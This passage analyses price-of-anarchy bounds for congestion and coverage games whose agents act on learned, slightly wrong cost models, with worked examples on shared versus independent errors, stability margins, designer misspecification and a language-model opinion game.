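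Take a finite game with n agents whose true costs are (λ, μ)-smooth in the ordinary sense. Let s be an equilibrium of the perceived game and s* an optimal outcome. Suppose that each agent's learned cost is within ε of its true cost at s and at (s*_i, s_−i), the outcome in which agent i alone switches to its part in the optimum. Then

C_i(s) ≤ Ĉ_i(s) + ε ≤ Ĉ_i(s*_i, s_−i) + ε ≤ C_i(s*_i, s_−i) + 2ε.

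The middle step is the equilibrium condition, and the other two use the accuracy of the model. Adding up over all agents and applying smoothness gives C(s) ≤ λOPT + μC(s) + 2nε, so that

C(s) ≤ (λOPT + 2nε)/(1 − μ).

In congestion games with affine costs, the constants are (5/3, 1/3) and the bound becomes 2.5·OPT + 3nε. If the vans' trips would average 20 minutes in the optimum and the model is within one minute of the truth, the upper bound on the average trip time rises from 50 minutes to 53.

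The error term cannot be smaller in general. In the three-player detour game, main resources cost 2x and side resources cost x. When everyone takes the detour, each player's cost is 9, and returning alone would cost 8. If the learned model puts both options at 8.5, nobody returns. The total cost is then 27, while the optimum is 9. With ε = 0.5, the bound is 2.5 × 9 + 3 × 3 × 0.5 = 27, which equals the total cost.

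The proof's assumption is stronger than necessary, because an agent's errors matter only when it underestimates the cost of the current outcome or overestimates the cost of switching. An error that adds the same amount to the cost of all of an agent's options cancels out. Since the errors are summed over agents, 2nε can be replaced by the sum of each agent's own two errors, so a few agents with poor models do limited damage if the rest have good ones.

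For agents that are still learning, the regret term carries over from Roughgarden's argument. If agent i has average regret R_i in its learned cost, the average social cost is at most

(λOPT + 2nε + R_1 + … + R_n)/(1 − μ).

Here the errors only need to average at most ε over the rounds played. More rounds can shrink the regret terms, but the 2nε term remains until the model improves.

### Accuracy where the agents do not go

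Developers usually test a prediction model by its average error on a sample of past cases, but a low average error does not imply a small ε. Suppose agents choose among 1,000 routes with a true cost of 1 and one route with a true cost of M = 100. The learned model is exactly right about the 1,000 good routes but predicts a cost of 0.5 for the bad one. Its average error over all routes is 99.5/1,001, or about 0.1, yet every agent takes the bad route, and the social cost is 100 times the optimum. Adding enough good routes makes the average error as small as we like without changing what the agents do.

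Averaging squared errors instead would flag this model, because its mean squared error is about 9.9. But with a million good routes, it would also fall to about 0.01.

Choosing the lowest prediction favours routes whose costs the model underestimates. If 1,000 routes all cost 1 and the predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest prediction is about 0.68 on average, an error of more than three standard deviations.

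Experience can correct some of these mistakes. Agents that take the route costing 100 find out its true cost, and they will soon stop taking it if the model learns from their trips. Overestimates are harder to discover. Suppose instead that the 1,000 routes cost 100 each, and the remaining route costs 1 but appears to cost 101. Nobody takes the remaining route, so the model never gets the data that would correct its estimate. Its predictions are exact for every route in use, but the social cost is again 100 times the optimum. This is why the bound requires accuracy at (s*_i, s_−i), an outcome that may never occur. A developer can check accuracy there only by sending some agents down routes that look bad, or by having reliable knowledge of those routes from elsewhere.

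*Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games* (2017) places a similar condition on payoffs. It studies two-player games whose equilibria move only slightly when each entry of the payoff table changes by at most ε. In such a game, an approximate table is enough to find strategies close to a true equilibrium. But the condition limits the error in every entry, including those for outcomes the players avoid.

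### One shared model or many different ones

Many agents may run copies of the same model and so make the same mistakes. In large traffic, a shared error has a lower worst case than errors that differ between drivers. At q = 2 on affine roads, the worst ratio is 2.286 for a shared error and 4 for differing errors. For absolute errors in finite games, sharing the error does not lower the worst case. In the detour game, a single model can mislead all three players by putting a main resource at 3.75 instead of 4 when it has two users, and at 6.5 instead of 6 when it has three. A player who stays on her detour uses two main resources with two users each, but if she returned to her own main resource, she would be its third user. The error therefore does not cancel between her options, and the total is again 27.

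Worst-case analysis does not account for how likely a mistake is, and once likelihood is considered, sharing a model can raise the cost. Suppose a large population chooses between a road that costs 1 and a road that costs 1 + 2x, where x is the fraction of agents on it. In the optimum, everyone takes the first road. Each model has a 10% chance of treating the second road as free.

- If all agents share one model, there is a 10% chance that everyone takes the second road, at a cost of 3. The expected cost per agent is 1.2.
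- If the agents have independent models, about 10% of them take the second road every time, at a cost of 1.2. The average cost is 1.02.

The same rate of mistakes does ten times as much damage when the agents make them together, because they crowd onto the same road. If the second road had a constant cost, the expected damage would be the same whether the agents made their mistakes together or separately, and only its timing would differ.

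Training models separately may not make their errors independent. Wang (2026), in *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated*, trained five different types of classifier to detect network attacks or card fraud, giving each a different 60% of the data's features. On three datasets, the average correlation between two classifiers' predictions ranged from 0.958 to 0.978. Part of this correlation must reflect accuracy, since two good classifiers will both give high scores to real attacks. For the example with two roads, we would need the correlation between their errors.

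### Small errors near a worst-case equilibrium

The detour game with all costs equal to the load has a weakness that we met earlier: at its worst equilibrium, each player is indifferent between staying and returning. Joshua Seaton and Philip Brown showed in *On the Intrinsic Fragility of the Price of Anarchy* (2023) how this limits bad equilibria more generally. They use the *stability margin* S. To compute it, we add up what each agent would lose by switching alone to its part in the optimum, and divide the sum by the social cost. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, give the resulting bound as

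max{1, λ/(1 − μ + S)}.

The bound follows from the smoothness proof. By the definition of S, if each agent alone switched to its strategy in the optimal outcome, the agents' costs after switching would add up to (1 + S)C(s). Smoothness limits this sum to λOPT + μC(s), so C(s) is at most λ/(1 + S − μ) times OPT. The more the agents would lose by switching, the smaller this factor is. For affine congestion games it is 2.5 at S = 0, 2.17 at S = 0.1 and 1.43 at S = 0.5. At S = 1 it is 1, so the equilibrium must be optimal.

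Hill and colleagues extend the result to congestion games with local tolls, where the ordinary smoothness bound does not apply. They compute an upper bound for each S with a linear program, whose size grows exponentially with the number of agents. For eight agents and polynomial costs up to degree three, the bound fell steadily as S rose, both without tolls and under three kinds of toll. Without tolls, it was also lower than Seaton and Brown's bound for some values of S. Hill and colleagues have not proved that their bound is the lowest possible. They prove that in any game that reaches the worst-case price of anarchy, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the optimum. They conclude that such equilibria are probably rare, and that agents may avoid them by randomizing among their lowest-cost actions.

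Learned objectives weaken this reassurance, because an error can break the tie in either direction. If the model underestimates the detour's cost by 0.01, every player strictly prefers to stay on it. The stability margin, measured in true cost, can then be negative. In the game with a total of 27, each player could lower its true cost by 1 by returning, so S = −3/27 = −1/9, and the formula gives a ratio of exactly 3. The additive bound is the same inequality with S at least −2nε/C(s).

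The chance that the bad equilibrium persists when players are tied between staying and returning again depends on whether their errors are shared. Suppose small random errors are equally likely to favour staying and returning. The bad equilibrium persists only if all three players stay, which has probability 1/8 if their errors are independent and 1/2 if a single error affects all three in the same way.

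A tiny error can also create a bad equilibrium where the true game has none. Suppose ten agents can share a resource that costs 10.01 or one that costs 1. If all ten use the expensive one, each pays 1.001 but could pay 1 by switching, so the only pure equilibrium of the true game is the optimum, in which they all share the cheaper one. If the agents' model underestimates that 1.001 share by 0.001, staying looks as good as switching, and the total cost can be 10.01 times the optimum. The price of anarchy of a single game therefore doesn't reliably predict how its agents will do with slightly wrong costs. The smoothness bound for ten players who share costs is 10 even without errors, and the error raises it only to 10.01.

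In *The Price of Uncertainty*, Balcan, Blum and Mansour study a related danger in games, including cost sharing and routing, where players repeatedly improve their choices while costs fluctuate slightly. They find that in certain cases even extremely small fluctuations can drive play to states of much higher social cost. The additive bound limits how bad an outcome can be once the agents settle in it, or how bad outcomes can be on average if the agents' regret is low, but it doesn't prevent them from drifting from a good equilibrium to the worst one.

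### When the designer's model is wrong

The designer may also have the wrong model. Chiu and Ferguson (2025), in *Robustness of Incentive Mechanisms Against System Misspecification in Congestion Games*, study tolls that a designer computes from inaccurate information about a finite congestion game. The two-player design from the previous section illustrates the risk. It gives each player a rebate of 0.6 for sharing a resource, which lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to 5/3.

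If the designer believes that all costs rise half as fast with the load as they really do, the rebate is only 0.3 and the price of anarchy is 1.875, so the design still helps. If the designer believes that they rise twice as fast, the rebate is 1.2, and sharing appears to cost each player 0.8 instead of 2. Two players may then share a resource even if each could use a separate one alone for 0.8. They pay a total of 4 instead of 1.6, a ratio of 2.5, so this rebate is worse than no rebate.

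### Agents that repair their own objectives

Sometimes an agent cannot use its designed objective after deployment. For example, a sensor whose utility depends on what the other sensors cover may lose contact with some of them. In *Robust Networked Multiagent Optimization*, Brown, Seaton and Marden (2023) ask whether agents can independently rewrite their own utility functions and keep some of the original guarantee.

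The first result is that, in general, no local method of redesign preserves any guarantee, even if the affected agents meet a condition meant to ensure that they are inconsequential. The second is that local redesigns exist for *submodular* objectives, where an additional agent adds less the more the others already do, under which the guarantee declines gradually as agents lose information.

Two small tasks illustrate the difficulty, though they do not prove the theorem. In the first, which is not submodular, two robots must lift a table together. If each has lost sight of the other and assumes it is idle, neither assigns any value to lifting. In the second, which is submodular, either of two sensors can cover a valuable site. Assuming the other is idle works here, because at worst both sensors cover the site. Assuming the other is active would help the robots but could lead the sensors to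 leave the site uncovered.

Seaton and Brown's *All Stable Equilibria Have Improved Performance Guarantees in Submodular Maximization* cites a guarantee that, in submodular problems where k agents cannot observe the others, the optimum is at most k + 2 times as good as any equilibrium. The paper proves better guarantees for stable equilibria. Their earlier paper, *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021), suggests that algorithms can exploit the fragility of the price of anarchy to compensate for communication failures during operation.

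Wesley and Brown (2026), in *Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy*, tested how common bad equilibria are. They generated 18,000 random problems in which two to six agents each choose one of up to nine resources, and each resource's value counts once however many agents choose it. Each agent's utility was the value it added, and the agents took turns choosing their best response. The theory guarantees that every equilibrium achieves at least half of the optimal value. No equilibrium in these problems fell below 51.5% of the optimal value, and the worst result per problem averaged 96%.

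They then removed observation links one at a time, which gave about 270,000 problems. Agents treated anyone they could not observe as doing nothing, one of the repairs Brown, Seaton and Marden describe. In 3.93% of the problems, the worst result was at or below half of the optimum. Some problems no longer had a pure equilibrium, so the agents could keep changing their choices forever. The random problems were small, and many had enough agents to cover nearly everything, which makes a good result easy. The agents also computed their utilities exactly from what they could see, whereas learned utilities would add their own errors to the missing information.

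### Language models in an opinion game

In *Agent-based Modeling* (Jiang, Teng and colleagues, 2026), language models play a game with a measurable social cost. Each agent starts with an opinion on gun control or abortion, taken from Reddit comments and placed on a scale from −1 to 1. Each round, agents exchange opinions with five others, then choose as new neighbours the five whose expressed opinions are closest to their starting opinion. An agent's cost is the sum of the squared differences between its expressed opinion and its neighbours', plus a penalty for moving away from its starting opinion.

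Some agents choose the number that minimizes this cost. Others are language models that read their neighbours' messages and write a reply, which a separate model converts into a number. Jiang and colleagues varied the share of each type in nine steps, for both topics and three starting networks. They measured efficiency by dividing the social cost by the lowest cost a planner could reach on the same network. Populations of language models were less polarized than those of cost minimizers, but this ratio was about five times as high for them. Half of the gap came from agents that moved away from their starting opinions.

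An example with two agents shows how agreement can be inefficient. Suppose they start with opinions −1 and 1, and each puts equal weight on agreeing with the other and on keeping its own opinion. If each minimizes its own cost, they settle at −1/3 and 1/3, for a total cost of 1.78. The lowest possible total is 1.6, at −0.2 and 0.2. If they agree completely by both moving to 0, the total is 2.

The fivefold difference is little evidence about the theorems, because the experiment does not meet their assumptions. The action set is fixed, since every reply is converted to a number between −1 and 1. But the prompts contain neither the cost function nor the agent's starting opinion as a number, so there is no reason to expect the agents to have low regret in this cost. Jiang and colleagues define equilibrium so that whatever a language model writes counts as its strategy. The network also changes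 while the agents play, although it stabilized in every run. There is no general guarantee even for agents that minimize cost. Jiang and colleagues cite results that the price of anarchy is at most 9/8 on fixed undirected networks but unbounded on directed ones, and the networks in the experiment are directed.

The experiment's data would make it possible to measure regret. If an agent has K neighbours, puts weight ρ on its starting opinion, and expresses z when its best response is z′, its cost is K(1 + ρ)(z − z′)² above the minimum. With five neighbours and ρ = 1, an agent that is 0.3 away from its best response has an extra cost of 0.9. The average regret would show how much of the inefficiency comes from poor responses and how much would remain if every language model minimized its cost.

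### Calibrated models with a misleading average

A model is *calibrated* if, for example, 80% of the cases it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be positive. Wang argues that the average of several calibrated models can be badly wrong because of how each model is rewarded. In the main simulation, five models reported the probability of an event with a base rate of 30%, and their beliefs had a correlation of 0.5. A coordinator raised an alarm if the average report reached 0.3. When each model minimized its own Brier score, the squared difference between its report and the outcome (0 or 1), the coordinator missed 7.25 times as many events as with truthful reports. When each model was rewarded for its marginal contribution to the group's accuracy, the coordinator missed about as many events as with truthful reports.

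This ratio compares the outcome with truthful reports, whereas the usual price of anarchy compares it with the optimum. The explanation for the ratio also has problems. Wang assumes that the true probability, given everyone's beliefs, is the average of those beliefs. A model's best report then combines its own belief with what it expects the others to believe. But when a calibrated model believes the probability is 0.8, the event happens 80% of the time, so its best report is 0.8. If the models' beliefs have the same variance, Wang's assumption and calibration can both hold only if all the models always believe the same thing.

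Wang's formula for the best report, even if we accept it, does not obviously lead to missed events. Suppose a model's expectation of the others' beliefs is a linear function of its own belief. A belief of 0.8 then becomes a report of 0.6, and a belief of 0.1 becomes 0.18. All reports move towards 0.3, which is also the alarm threshold, so the average report reaches the threshold exactly when the average belief does. The coordinator would miss the same events as with truthful reports.

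Wang proves a formula for the bias with two models and conjectures one for larger groups. For five models, the conjectured formula gives a bias of about 0.027, but the simulation produced 0.375, so most of the effect must come from something else, perhaps how the simulation generates beliefs or measures bias. Wang also calls the ratio of 7.25 conservative because real classifiers had correlations above 0.95. But under the formula for the best report, higher correlation would weaken the effect by bringing reports closer to beliefs.

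The claim that individual calibration is not enough is correct, but for a simpler reason. Suppose an attack starts with a 50% probability, and two detectors with independent evidence each put it at 80%. Each piece of evidence alone makes the odds 4 to 1, and both together make the odds 16 to 1, or about 94%. The average of the two reports is still 80%. Neither detector has a wrong objective, and a coordinator can fix the problem by combining the reports differently.

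In this setting, the theorems' behavioural assumptions are easy to meet. The possible reports are fixed, the scoring rule is stable, and a model's Brier score does not depend on the other models' reports, so each model can find its best report alone. But a bound on missed events would also require a smoothness inequality relating missed events to Brier scores, and Wang does not provide one.

### Applying the bound without knowing the objective

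Nobody can write down a language model's perceived cost in a routing game, so ε is hard to measure. We can avoid the problem by measuring regret in true cost. As with altruistic learners, the ordinary bound then applies whatever the agents are trying to do. If agents in an affine congestion game could each have saved two minutes per trip by sticking to one route, their average trip takes at most three minutes more than 2.5 times the optimal average. In a simulated network, an experimenter can compute these savings from the loads. On real roads, she needs a model of what the other routes would have cost, and the model's errors enter the bound in the same way as the agents' errors.

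The guarantee can still hold when agents invent new actions. The proof compares each agent's choice with its action in the optimum, so that action must remain available. A van that discovers a new route over ordinary roads still plays a game with the same constants. If it discovers that it can drive across a pedestrian square, the harm to pedestrians may not satisfy the inequality, in which case the bound no longer applies.

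The proof also allows retraining if we measure each round's regret and error with the cost model used in that round. Changes in the true game are more serious. Suppose one of two roads is free and the other costs 1, and the costs swap every day. Each road costs 1/2 on average, so an agent that always takes the same one has no regret, even though it could avoid all cost by switching daily.
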